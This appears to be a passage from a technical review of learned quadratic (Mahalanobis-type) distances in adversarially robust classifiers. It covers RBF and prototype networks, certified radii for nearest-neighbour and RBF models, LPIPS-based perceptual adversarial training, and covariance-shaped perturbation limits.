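The effect of adding the block is eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. The effect of the matrix is more than three times its standard error with learned widths, but with fixed widths it is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The matrix may work better with learned widths, but the difference between these two effects is only 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to establish this.

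In the paper's text, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support the learned matrix by comparing its clean score of 0.821 with 0.772 for an identity matrix, both with learned widths. This comparison is useful because it changes only the matrix. However, someone who doesn't learn the matrix can also fix the widths, and the identity matrix with fixed widths scores 0.800. Against that stronger baseline, the gain on clean images falls from 0.049 to 0.021, which is less than its standard error of 0.026.

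The weaker baseline also illustrates the difference between what a network can represent and what training finds. A network with learned widths can represent everything its fixed-width version can, since training could leave the widths at their starting values. Yet the learned-width network scored lower on clean images and under both attacks. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the added flexibility did not guarantee a better result.

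The standard errors reflect only how much the scores vary between images. All versions were tested on the same 150 images, so comparing them image by image would probably give smaller standard errors. But Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Two runs of the same version could differ by a few hundredths, and in the table that difference would look like an effect of the matrix.

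After 30 iterations, learning both the matrix and the widths lowered the share of healthy pixels marked as lesion from 6.2% to 4.2%, but raised the share of lesion pixels missed from 13.8% to 14.9%. Learning only the matrix lowered the missed share to 11.6%. For a doctor who mainly wants to avoid missing part of a lesion, the matrix-only version is therefore better than the version with the best Dice score.

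The ablation's main weakness is that it relies on a short attack. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the MNIST version of this defence to zero, so some of the differences in the table, including the large gain from the Euclidean block, may reflect how much each version masks its gradients.

### Accuracy by rank in deep-RBF networks

The deep-RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues have a separate matrix for each class, so a single linear layer cannot absorb all the matrices. This makes the networks a fairer test of whether learned matrices help. The table gives clean accuracy on MNIST with squared Euclidean lengths, for matrices that weight one, two, five or all ten directions of the feature space.

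| Matrix for each class | Hinge loss | Soft loss | LeNet-5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, not learned | 98.46% | 98.35% | 97.18% |
| Learned, rank one | 98.49% | 99.03% | 88.13% |
| Learned, rank two | 98.99% | 99.00% | 93.64% |
| Learned, rank five | 98.88% | 98.96% | 95.58% |

With the hinge loss, learned matrices of rank two classified 53 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the identity did, a gain of 0.53 percentage points. But the hinge and soft losses differ by a similar amount at rank one, 0.54 points, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues attribute the differences between those losses to random starting values and the choice of settings. The gain from the matrix could have the same cause. They also used a margin λ of 50 for the identity and 550 for the learned matrices, which may have affected training.

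None of these networks beat an ordinary softmax network with the same feature extractor, which reached 99.06%. The learned matrices therefore only recovered accuracy that the Euclidean version had lost. With the LeNet-5 loss, they lowered accuracy sharply, to 88.13% at rank one. The same architecture reached 99.03% with the soft loss, so it could represent a good classifier, but training with the LeNet-5 loss did not find one.

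Habib Zadeh and colleagues used sums of absolute values and rank-two matrices in all their attack experiments. They did not vary the rank in these experiments, so it is unclear whether the robustness they report comes from the matrix or from the distance-based output, the loss or the option to reject an input.

### Full and diagonal matrices in image retrieval

An image retrieval system ranks images by their similarity to a given photograph. In *Image Retrieval Methods in the Dissimilarity Space*, Kiran, Vishnu and colleagues (2024) compare a full Mahalanobis-type matrix, trained together with the network, with an alternative that has only one weight per feature. The table gives the share of searches in which the top-ranked image was correct. The baseline figures match those they list elsewhere for a dataset of 200 bird species.

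| Network | Cross-entropy baseline | Full learned matrix | One weight per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 63.9% | 64.17% | 65.2% |
| ViT-S | 86.6% | 88.1% | 88.8% |

The full matrix improved the ViT by 1.5 points but the ResNet by only 0.27, and with two or four guesses instead of one, it made the ResNet slightly worse than the baseline. The simpler alternative had the best single-guess result with both networks. Kiran and colleagues suggest that it overfits less because it has fewer parameters.

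They also argue that the alternative amounts to learning a diagonal matrix. This is only roughly true, because the alternative sums weighted absolute differences rather than squared ones. It also adds a layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and applies a ReLU, and it is trained with a hinge loss to classify pairs of images as same or different. Any of these changes could explain its lead of about one point, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the lead is chance.

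Scaling by a positive weight gives the same result before or after a ReLU, so the extra layer could absorb any positive weights that the classifier applies afterwards. If the weights are redundant and the method still does better, the improvement must come from something else, such as the loss or the extra layer itself.

Kiran and colleagues also trained their classifier on frozen features, where the network cannot adapt. The ViT's result rose from 86.6% to 88.3%, most of the improvement achieved by full training. The ResNet's rose from 63.9% to 64.4%, less than half of the improvement achieved by full training. A trained distance can therefore help a frozen network, which is consistent with the absorption argument. However, these results are all on clean images.

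### A matrix with no network to absorb it

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) classifies an input by the nearest of several trained prototypes. Standard LVQ has no layers before the distance, so a learned matrix makes the model more flexible. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019), the version with a learned matrix was highly vulnerable and consistently scored below all the other models. Two versions without a learned matrix were about as robust as the best neural-network defences of the time.

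Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in distances learned for nearest-neighbour classifiers. So even if a network cannot absorb the matrix, the matrix may not make the network more robust.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test could follow the design of *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, which changes only the final distance layer and keeps the rest of the network, the optimiser, the data order and the random seeds the same. In its image experiments, cosine distance was the most reliable and Mahalanobis distance gave the most variable results. The paper measures accuracy, interpretability and energy use, but not robustness.

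A test of the learned matrix could compare three versions of the same RBF network, all with learned widths:

1. The matrix stays fixed at the identity.
2. Training adjusts the matrix.
3. The matrix stays fixed, but the network has an extra linear layer of the same size before the block, and passes the output of that layer on to the rest of the network as well.

If the learned matrix beats the fixed one but not the extra layer, the benefit comes from adding a linear layer and has little to do with the distance. If it beats both, keeping the matrix separate from the features helps somewhat. If all three perform alike, the network doesn't need the matrix in practice.

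All versions would need adversarial training, because without it they might all have zero robust accuracy, leaving no difference to measure. The tests should use both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the attacks should include AutoAttack and one that targets the distances directly. Each version would also need several training runs. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, then with five runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of one point.

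## When can a learned distance guarantee robustness?

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. A guarantee needs a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction provably stays the same. If a classifier picks the class with the nearest centre, we can often calculate this radius exactly in feature space. It is harder to work out how large a change to the pixels that radius allows.

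### The margin between two centres

Suppose that all classes share one matrix M, and compare the distances from a feature vector z to the centres c₁ and c₂:

D(z, c₁) − D(z, c₂) = −2(c₁ − c₂)ᵀMz + c₁ᵀMc₁ − c₂ᵀMc₂

The term zᵀMz has cancelled, so the difference is linear in z and the boundary is a flat hyperplane, perpendicular to M(c₁ − c₂). Write D for the squared distance between the centres, (c₁ − c₂)ᵀM(c₁ − c₂). At c₁ the difference is −D, and a step δ changes it by −2(c₁ − c₂)ᵀMδ. The shortest step that brings it to zero is perpendicular to the boundary and has length

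margin at c₁ = D / (2‖M(c₁ − c₂)‖)

For any other z in the region of class 1, the numerator is D(z, c₂) − D(z, c₁). With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest value among the wrong classes. For an L-infinity limit, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of M(c₁ − c₂) replaces its Euclidean length.

Suppose the covariance matrix is [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]], as in the first section, and the centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). With the inverse covariance as M, D is 11.11, M(c₁ − c₂) has length 5.24, and the margin is 1.06. With the identity matrix, the margin is 2, half the distance between the centres. Allowing for the correlation therefore almost halves the worst-case margin. The centres don't differ in the second feature, but the inverse covariance gives it a large weight because it helps to predict the ordinary variation in the first, and an attacker can exploit this by changing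 the second feature.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D is at most ‖c₁ − c₂‖ times ‖M(c₁ − c₂)‖, so no M gives a larger margin at a centre than the Euclidean distance does, as the first section noted. For points away from the centre, the comparison depends on how far the attacker can move the features. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the accuracies are as follows.

| Largest movement in feature space | Inverse covariance | Identity |
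|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.1% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 69.1% |

The inverse covariance is better up to a movement of about 0.62, and Euclidean distance is better beyond that.

### Separate matrices for each class

If each class has its own matrix, the term zᵀ(M₁ − M₂)z remains and the boundary is curved; it may be an ellipsoid around one of the centres. The formula for a shared matrix can then give a margin that is too large. In the one-feature example from the previous section, where D_A = 4z² and D_B = (z − 3)², class A covered the interval from −3 to 1. Putting A's weight of 4 into the formula gives a margin of 1.5 at A's centre, but the boundary is only 1 away.

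A safe bound uses the square roots of the distances. Write M_k = L_kL_kᵀ, and let s_k be the largest factor by which L_kᵀ can stretch a vector. A step of length r changes √D_k by at most s_k r, so the prediction cannot switch from A to B while

r < (√D_B − √D_A) / (s_A + s_B)

At A's centre, this gives 3/(2 + 1) = 1, which is exact. In higher dimensions, the bound is usually too low. In the example with the shared inverse covariance, it gives 0.92 instead of 1.06.

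### From features back to pixels

To turn a margin in feature space into a certified radius for the input, we need to know how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. The Lipschitz constant K of a network is the largest ratio of the distance the features move to the distance the input moves. If the features have a margin m, no perturbation of L2 length below m/K can change the prediction. Pang, Du and Zhu's argument for widely spaced centres lacked this step from feature margin to input radius.

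K usually takes too much computation to find exactly, but the product of the layers' largest stretching factors is an upper bound. A ReLU never increases distances, so it contributes a factor of 1. If each of three layers can triple the length of a change, the bound is 27. A feature margin of 1.06 then certifies a radius of only 0.039, and certifying robustness up to the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 would require a margin of 13.5.

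The result underestimates robustness for two reasons. Successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most, and the features may move mostly parallel to the boundary. With a shared matrix, we can avoid the second problem by bounding how fast (c₁ − c₂)ᵀMf(x) changes with the input x, where f(x) is the feature vector. If it changes by at most S per unit change in x, the certified radius is (D(z, c₂) − D(z, c₁)) / (2S).

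### Which matrix gives the largest margin in the input?

A Lipschitz constant treats all movements in feature space as equally easy for the attacker. If some are easier than others, M can account for this. None of the papers discussed below derives the following result, but its proof takes only a few lines.

Take an image whose features lie exactly at c₁, and suppose that the network is linear near it, so that a small perturbation δ moves the features by Jδ. The Jacobian J has one row per feature and one column per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that value. Networks built from linear layers and ReLUs are exactly linear in a small region around almost every input. Write u for c₁ − c₂ and G for JJᵀ. Replacing δ with Jδ in the earlier calculation gives the margin in the input:

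uᵀMu / (2‖JᵀMu‖) = uᵀMu / (2√(uᵀMGMu))

If G is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

uᵀMu = (G^(−1/2)u)ᵀ(G^(1/2)Mu) ≤ √(uᵀG⁻¹u) √(uᵀMGMu)

The margin is therefore at most ½√(uᵀG⁻¹u). Setting M = G⁻¹ = (JJᵀ)⁻¹ reaches this maximum, wherever the other centre lies.

The quantity √(uᵀG⁻¹u) is the length of the smallest input perturbation that moves the features from c₁ to c₂. The best matrix therefore places the boundary halfway between the centres, where distance is measured by the size of the change to the pixels.

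G = JJᵀ is also the covariance that the features would have if we added independent noise of variance 1 to every pixel value of an image. An inverse covariance is therefore the right kind of matrix for this purpose, provided that the covariance comes from perturbing one image rather than, as is usual, from comparing clean ones.

Classes A and B from the first section show how much this matters. Their centres are (0, 0) and (2, −1), and both have the covariance matrix given above. Suppose the two features depend on different pixels, and an input change of length 1 can move the first feature by 1 or the second by 4. The accuracies again assume Gaussian classes, and ε is the L2 limit on the input change.

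| Matrix M | Margin at the centre | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse covariance of the data | 0.25 | 94.3% | 62.0% | 16.6% |
| Identity | 0.56 | 77.9% | 68.9% | 58.6% |
| (JJᵀ)⁻¹ | 1.01 | 69.6% | 66.0% | 62.2% |

The matrix that maximises the margin at the centre has the lowest clean accuracy, because it ignores how the data vary. Accuracy at a given ε is highest with a compromise, (Σ + tJJᵀ)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the data and t rises from zero as ε increases. At ε = 0.2, the best t is about 0.16, which gives an accuracy of 69.4%.

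In a real network, J changes from image to image, so no single matrix is best for all of them. JJᵀ also has no inverse if some feature is inactive near the image, or if one feature is a fixed combination of others. One could average JJᵀ over the training images and add a small multiple of the identity, but the result would no longer be guaranteed to be optimal.

A trainable linear layer can absorb this matrix like any other shared matrix. If (JJᵀ)⁻¹ = LLᵀ, applying Lᵀ to the features changes the Jacobian to LᵀJ, and LᵀJJᵀL is the identity, so the transformed features never move further than the input does. A network trained to have this property would not need the matrix, because Euclidean distance would already give the largest margin at the centre.

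### Certified distances for nearest neighbours

Most published guarantees use no neural network and apply the distance directly to the input. Wang and colleagues certify nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the closest training example. Their guarantee covers L2 perturbations and a Mahalanobis-type distance with one shared matrix.

They start from the margin formula above, with training examples in place of centres. An attack succeeds only if some wrong-class example ends up closer than every correct-class example. For each wrong-class example, they therefore take the largest margin over all correct-class examples. The smallest of these values over all wrong-class examples is a certified radius. With a single neighbour, they can also compute the exact minimal perturbation by solving a series of quadratic programs, and the simpler bound lets them skip most of these.

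Because the bound is an explicit function of M, ARML (adversarially robust metric learning) can train M to increase it. Training starts with M as the identity matrix. Each step compares a training example with two random nearby examples, one of the same class and one of a different class, and changes M to increase the margin.

The table shows the resulting error rates on MNIST. These rates are exact, so no stronger attack within the same radius could raise them. NCA, LMNN, ITML and LFDA are older methods that learn a matrix for accuracy on clean inputs.

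| Distance | Clean error | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ITML | 7.3% | 57.1% | 92.8% |
| LFDA | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% |

LMNN and Euclidean distance had almost the same clean error, but at a radius of 1 LMNN got nearly every image wrong. NCA and LMNN were also less robust than Euclidean distance on four of the other five datasets. The exception was Splice, where Euclidean distance already had a clean error of 32.0%. LFDA did worst on MNIST. It is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which makes it the method in this list most similar to the inverse covariance.

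ARML was more robust than Euclidean distance on all six datasets, but sometimes only slightly. On Pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, its error at a radius of 0.2 was 34.4%, compared with 34.7% for Euclidean distance. The certified perturbations are also small. On MNIST, an L2 radius of 1 covers every L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.036, while the attacks in earlier sections used a limit of 0.3.

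The guarantee becomes looser when several neighbours vote. With 11 neighbours and a radius of 1, ARML's certified error on MNIST was 27.6%, but the attack it was tested against caused an error of only 7.7%. The true worst-case error lies between the two. Wang and colleagues leave nonlinear distances, including those computed by deep networks, to future work. One could apply their bound to a network's features, but would still have to divide the result by a Lipschitz constant.

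### Enlarging the margin during training

*Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same margin formula to improve LMNN. LMNN requires each training example to be closer to its neighbours of the same class than to examples of other classes, by a fixed gap in squared distance. Such a gap doesn't ensure robustness, because multiplying M by 100 makes every gap 100 times as large without moving the boundaries.

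Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance that an example would have to move in the input space before a wrong neighbour became closer. If this margin is r and the target is τ, the penalty is

max(0, τ² − r²)

The penalty is τ² if the wrong neighbour is already closer. On a subset of MNIST with 2,000 training images, the penalty raised the average margin from 0.153 to 0.223 and accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 91.2%. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters, the average margin rose from 0.110 to 0.125.

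Simpler methods may achieve much of the gain. A version of LMNN that favours low-rank matrices had an average margin of 0.222 on MNIST without the new penalty and only 0.226 with it. Yang and colleagues also found that a method that keeps M close to the identity was fairly robust. They explain that Euclidean distance is less sensitive to perturbations than distances trained to separate classes.

An average margin does not give the share of test inputs that are safe at a given radius, and Yang and colleagues tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. LMNN with the penalty beat plain LMNN on all ten smaller datasets in one noisy test, but random noise is far weaker than an attack of the same size. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that the random noise a linear classifier can withstand exceeds the smallest adversarial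 perturbation by a factor that grows with the square root of the input dimension. For 784 pixels and a 1% chance that the noise changes the prediction, their bounds on this factor are about 9 and 19. They measured a factor of 12 for a linear classifier that tells 4s from 5s in MNIST.

For their MNIST experiment, Yang and colleagues first reduce the 784 pixel values to 141 features with principal component analysis, then learn M for those features. They still compute the margin in the original pixels, which is possible because the reduction is linear. Their calculation is the Jacobian calculation above for a network with a single linear layer, where J is the same for every image. The rows of J are perpendicular and have length 1, so JJᵀ is the identity, and Euclidean distance gives the largest margin at a centre. J is not constant in a deep network, and Yang and colleagues, too, leave nonlinear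 distances to future work.

### How robust can a quadratic classifier be?

Fawzi and colleagues also derive limits on robustness that hold for any training method. They define robustness as the average L2 distance from an input to the boundary. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier that makes no errors, this average is at most half the distance between the class means. This bound agrees with the limit on the margin at a centre and applies to any matrix M shared by the classes, since the boundary is then flat.

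They also study quadratic classifiers, which decide by the sign of xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A. Two classes with the same centre at the origin and separate matrices M₁ and M₂ give a classifier of this kind, with A = M₂ − M₁. If it makes no errors, its robustness is at most

2√(K‖C₁ − C₂‖* / 2)

Here C₁ and C₂ contain the average product of each pair of input coordinates within each class, ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K now limits how unequal in size the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A may be. The class means do not appear, so a robust quadratic classifier may exist even when two classes have nearly the same mean, which rules out a robust linear one.

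A small example makes the difference concrete. The images have 2 × 2 pixels and contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel of the vertical images is also brighter by 0.05, and every pixel of the horizontal ones darker by 0.05. The best linear classifier adds up the pixels and makes no errors, but a change of length 0.1 fools it. The quadratic classifier

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

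detects the direction of the line instead. To fool it, an attacker has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes a change of length 0.71. The upper bound for this case is 2.19, so it is about three times too generous.

Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 4s from 5s. The average perturbation needed to change a classifier's decision was 0.08 for a linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for the best RBF classifier. Their test errors were 7.0%, 1% and 0.5%, respectively. They found these perturbations with a gradient search, which may miss smaller ones, particularly for the RBF classifier.

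These results concern two classes and distances measured in the input. The limits would still hold for changes in deep features, but they would not directly limit robustness to pixel changes, because the network may make some feature changes hard to produce by altering pixels.

### A quadratic network that can be checked exactly

A low error rate does not guarantee robustness, even when the network has exactly the right form for its task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) generated points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One of their networks sums the squared outputs of a linear layer W and compares the result with a threshold. This sum, ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx, is a learned quadratic distance from the origin with M = WᵀW.

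After rotating the axes and scaling the threshold to 1, the boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network makes no errors if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If some α is above 1, part of the inner sphere lies outside the ellipsoid, and if some α is below 1/1.3², part of the outer sphere lies inside it. Checking the 500 values of α is therefore enough to establish a guarantee.

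The network met this condition when it was trained on new examples throughout. With one million training examples, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet most of the 500 values were outside the range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). For a typical point, the values that are too high and those that are too low cancel out in the sum, but an attacker can look for a point where they do not. Gilmer and colleagues also started training from values that were all correct. After 1,000 steps, adversarial examples had appeared, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

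The most robust solution sets every α to 0.76, which puts a spherical boundary halfway between the two spheres. This is Euclidean distance with a single threshold. Being able to weight directions differently did not help on this task, and with limited data it caused the errors.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model with errors on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points on that sphere. If the error rate is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where d is the dimension and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. The relationship is much looser for real images. On MNIST, they construct a set that contains 1% of the images but whose average distance from an image is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate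 of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. Errors on MNIST could therefore be much further away without being rarer.

### A bound for RBF classifiers

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proves a certified radius for classifiers built from RBF units. The model compares an input with trained centres, and each class score is a weighted average of the units' responses. The absence of a pattern can also raise a class's score, but the argument is easiest to follow without this option.

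Suppose that each response is exp(−distance/σ), with the plain distance rather than its square. A step of length r changes every distance by at most r, so it multiplies every response by a factor between e^(−r/σ) and e^(r/σ). The correct score p_y therefore stays above a wrong score p_c as long as

r < (σ/2) log(p_y / p_c)

If the scores are 0.6 and 0.1 and σ is 1, the certified radius is 0.90. When the widths differ, σ is the smallest of them.

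Most RBF units use the squared distance, for which the radius is

−β/3 + √(β²/9 + (σ/6) log(p_y / p_c))

where β is the distance to the furthest centre. With the same scores and β = 3, the radius is only 0.14. Moving the furthest centre out to a distance of 9 would reduce it to 0.05, although a centre that far away has practically no influence on the prediction.

The version for plain distances holds for any distance derived from a norm, including √D when all centres share an invertible M. But the radius it gives limits the perturbation's size as measured by √D. To get a Euclidean radius, we have to divide it by the largest factor by which Lᵀ can stretch a vector.

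Saralajew and colleagues extend the result to the tangent distance, which measures how far an input is from a flat surface through the centre instead of from the centre. Its square is a learned quadratic distance with a separate matrix for each centre. Each matrix gives zero weight to directions within the surface and a weight of 1 to those perpendicular to it. Their bound for this distance is half as large as the one for Euclidean distance, but the halving seems unnecessary, because the proof requires only that a step of length r change the distance to a fixed surface by at most r, which is true here.

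The table shows their results on MNIST for L2 perturbations of up to 1. They measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack. GLVQ, a form of learning vector quantisation, has its own certificate.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| RBF model | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| RBF model, trained to increase the bound | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
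| Tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Tangent distance, trained to increase the bound | 91.9% | 70.8% | 1.6% |

The model with the best accuracy under attack has no certified accuracy. Training to increase the bound improved the certificate but lowered accuracy under attack, so the bound is too loose to be a good guide to robustness. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this looseness to their repeated use of the triangle inequality. They do not know why even the models without robust training withstand attacks so well. Exponential units can mask gradients, so the measured accuracy under attack may be too high.

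If the RBF units act on the features of a deep network, the bound covers only changes to the features, and extending it to changes in the input again requires the network's Lipschitz constant. Saralajew and colleagues tested robustness only without a feature extractor. When they placed exponential units on top of a deep network, some widths shrank so much that the centres stopped updating, and they could not train these models reliably.

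## Can a learned distance define which perturbations a network should resist?

Most attacks in the earlier sections were constrained by a pixel-wise distance, either L-infinity or L2. These distances match human vision poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but is hard to notice, whereas blurring can visibly spoil an image at a small L2 distance. A learned distance can replace them. The classifier can then be an ordinary softmax network, with the learned distance only determining which altered images it should still classify correctly.

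### LPIPS is a diagonal distance on deep features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). To compare two images, one runs both through a trained network such as AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. At each position in several layers, one scales the two feature vectors z and z′ to length 1 and computes

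‖w_l ⊙ (z − z′)‖²

where w_l holds one trained weight for each channel (feature) of layer l, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LPIPS is the average of this quantity over the positions in a layer, added up over the layers.

The expression expands to the sum of w_i²(z_i − z′_i)² over the channels i, which equals (z − z′)ᵀM(z − z′), where M is a diagonal matrix of the squared weights. LPIPS is therefore a learned quadratic distance without cross terms, so it cannot account for correlations between channels. If two channels respond to the same edge, a change in that edge counts twice. A full matrix for each layer could correct for this, but for AlexNet's five layers these matrices would have 160,320 distinct entries in total, compared with the 1,152 weights LPIPS uses.

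Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on about 300,000 human judgements. People saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. A small extra network predicted each choice from the two distances. Training adjusted the weights to improve these predictions while AlexNet stayed fixed. About half of the weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

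The features matter much more than the weights for matching human judgements. Averaged over six test sets, pixel-wise L2 distance agreed with 63.2% of human judgements, AlexNet features with equal weights agreed with 68.9%, and trained weights raised this to 69.8%. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Training AlexNet's features together with the weights raised agreement from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion used in training, but lowered it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the outputs of real image-processing software.

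### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS as the limit in adversarial training. They wanted a network that also resists kinds of attack it has not met in training. An attacker may alter an image x into any image x̃ that satisfies

‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε

where φ(x) stacks the normalised features of all the layers. This distance is the square root of LPIPS with every weight set to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the trained weights because LPIPS works well without them, and because this avoids the need for human judgements. So their results are not evidence for a learned matrix.

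Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image, search for an altered version that maximises the classifier's loss minus λ max(0, ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ − ε). The penalty is zero within the limit and grows outside it.
3. Update the classifier to reduce its cross-entropy loss on the altered images.

To save time, the search in step 2 does not look for the best λ, and some of its images exceed the limit. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues use a slower version, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), which keeps every image within the limit. The features φ can come from a separate AlexNet or from the classifier itself. If they come from the classifier, the distance changes during training. In principle, training could then make the features so sensitive that few altered images fit within the limit, which would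 make the classifier's task easier.

Their other attack shows what a perceptual limit means for the pixels. A small change δ moves the features by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from the previous section, so the limit on a step of size η becomes

δᵀJᵀJδ ≤ η²

This is a Mahalanobis-type distance on the pixels, with the matrix JᵀJ. The matrix generally has nonzero off-diagonal entries and differs from image to image. The most damaging step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, JᵀJ has diagonal entries 100 and 1 with zeros elsewhere, and g is (1, 1). An L2 attack would change both pixels equally, but the perceptual attack would change the second pixel a hundred times as much as the first.

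The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack shifts parts of the image slightly, and the recolouring attack changes its colours. "All four" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for L-infinity, 1 for L2 and 0.5 for LPA.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
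|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

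PAT did about as well as, or better than, training on all four attacks, while using none of them and taking a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best PAT network withstood the same four attacks plus one that exploited JPEG compression on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 adversarial training.

The tradeoff was lower accuracy on clean images and under L-infinity attack. The L-infinity and L2 figures come from AutoAttack, so they are fairly reliable, but 30.2% is about half of what current specialised models reach. PAT also gave little protection against LPA, the attack it was designed to resist, which left at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

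To check whether the distance matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images and asked whether the two images were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This supports using the distance to set comparable limits for different attacks. Because the correlation is between averages, it does not show that the distance matches human judgment for each image.

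### Limits that follow the data

Pixel-wise limits make even less sense for records whose attributes have different units and depend on one another. In a credit application, for example, age tends to rise with the number of dependents. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, therefore limit a perturbation δ by

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

and choose Ω so that ΩᵀΩ is the inverse covariance of the data. This makes ‖Ωδ‖ a Mahalanobis distance. It acts on the input attributes rather than on deep features, and Erdemir and colleagues estimate the matrix before training instead of learning it.

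In the two-feature example from the first section, a distance limit just large enough to allow the change (2, 1) would allow only a third of the change (2, −1), which goes against the correlation.

Erdemir and colleagues used this limit for adversarial training and compared it with a uniform L2 limit that gave perturbations of about the same average Euclidean length. Their preferred version computes the covariance only from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. They tested one network trained with each limit on malicious PDFs that an attack program had altered without breaking them. The network trained with the Mahalanobis limit detected 92.9% of these files, compared with 87.4% for the uniform limit and 11.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered files was 97.8%, 97.6% and 99.5%, respectively.

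The gains were larger when detecting spam accounts on Twitter. With training perturbations averaging 1.5 in length, the Mahalanobis limit raised the detection rate from 59.7% to 73.0% under the CW attack and from 64.5% to 98.4% under DeepFool. Both attacks used a library's default settings, so stronger versions might have lowered these figures.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the correlations. In the published training procedure, each step follows the ordinary gradient, and any perturbation that exceeds the limit is scaled down as a whole. The matrix therefore mainly affects the length of a perturbation, not its direction. However, the most damaging small step under a Mahalanobis limit points along Σg, where Σ is the covariance matrix and g is the gradient. In the two-feature example, where Σ = [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]], a gradient of (1, −1) gives the direction (2.4, 0.6). This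 step raises both features, whereas a step along the gradient would lower the second.

A covariance also captures only linear relationships between features. The Twitter records contain the number of followers, the number of accounts followed and the ratio between them, but a Mahalanobis limit cannot ensure that the altered ratio matches the altered counts. A covariance does not measure what an attacker can change either. For Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues also trained a network on changes limited to the groups of attributes that known attacks affect. They treated training with this expert knowledge as the best case, and training with the covariance of harmless programs came closest to it at all but one perturbation size.

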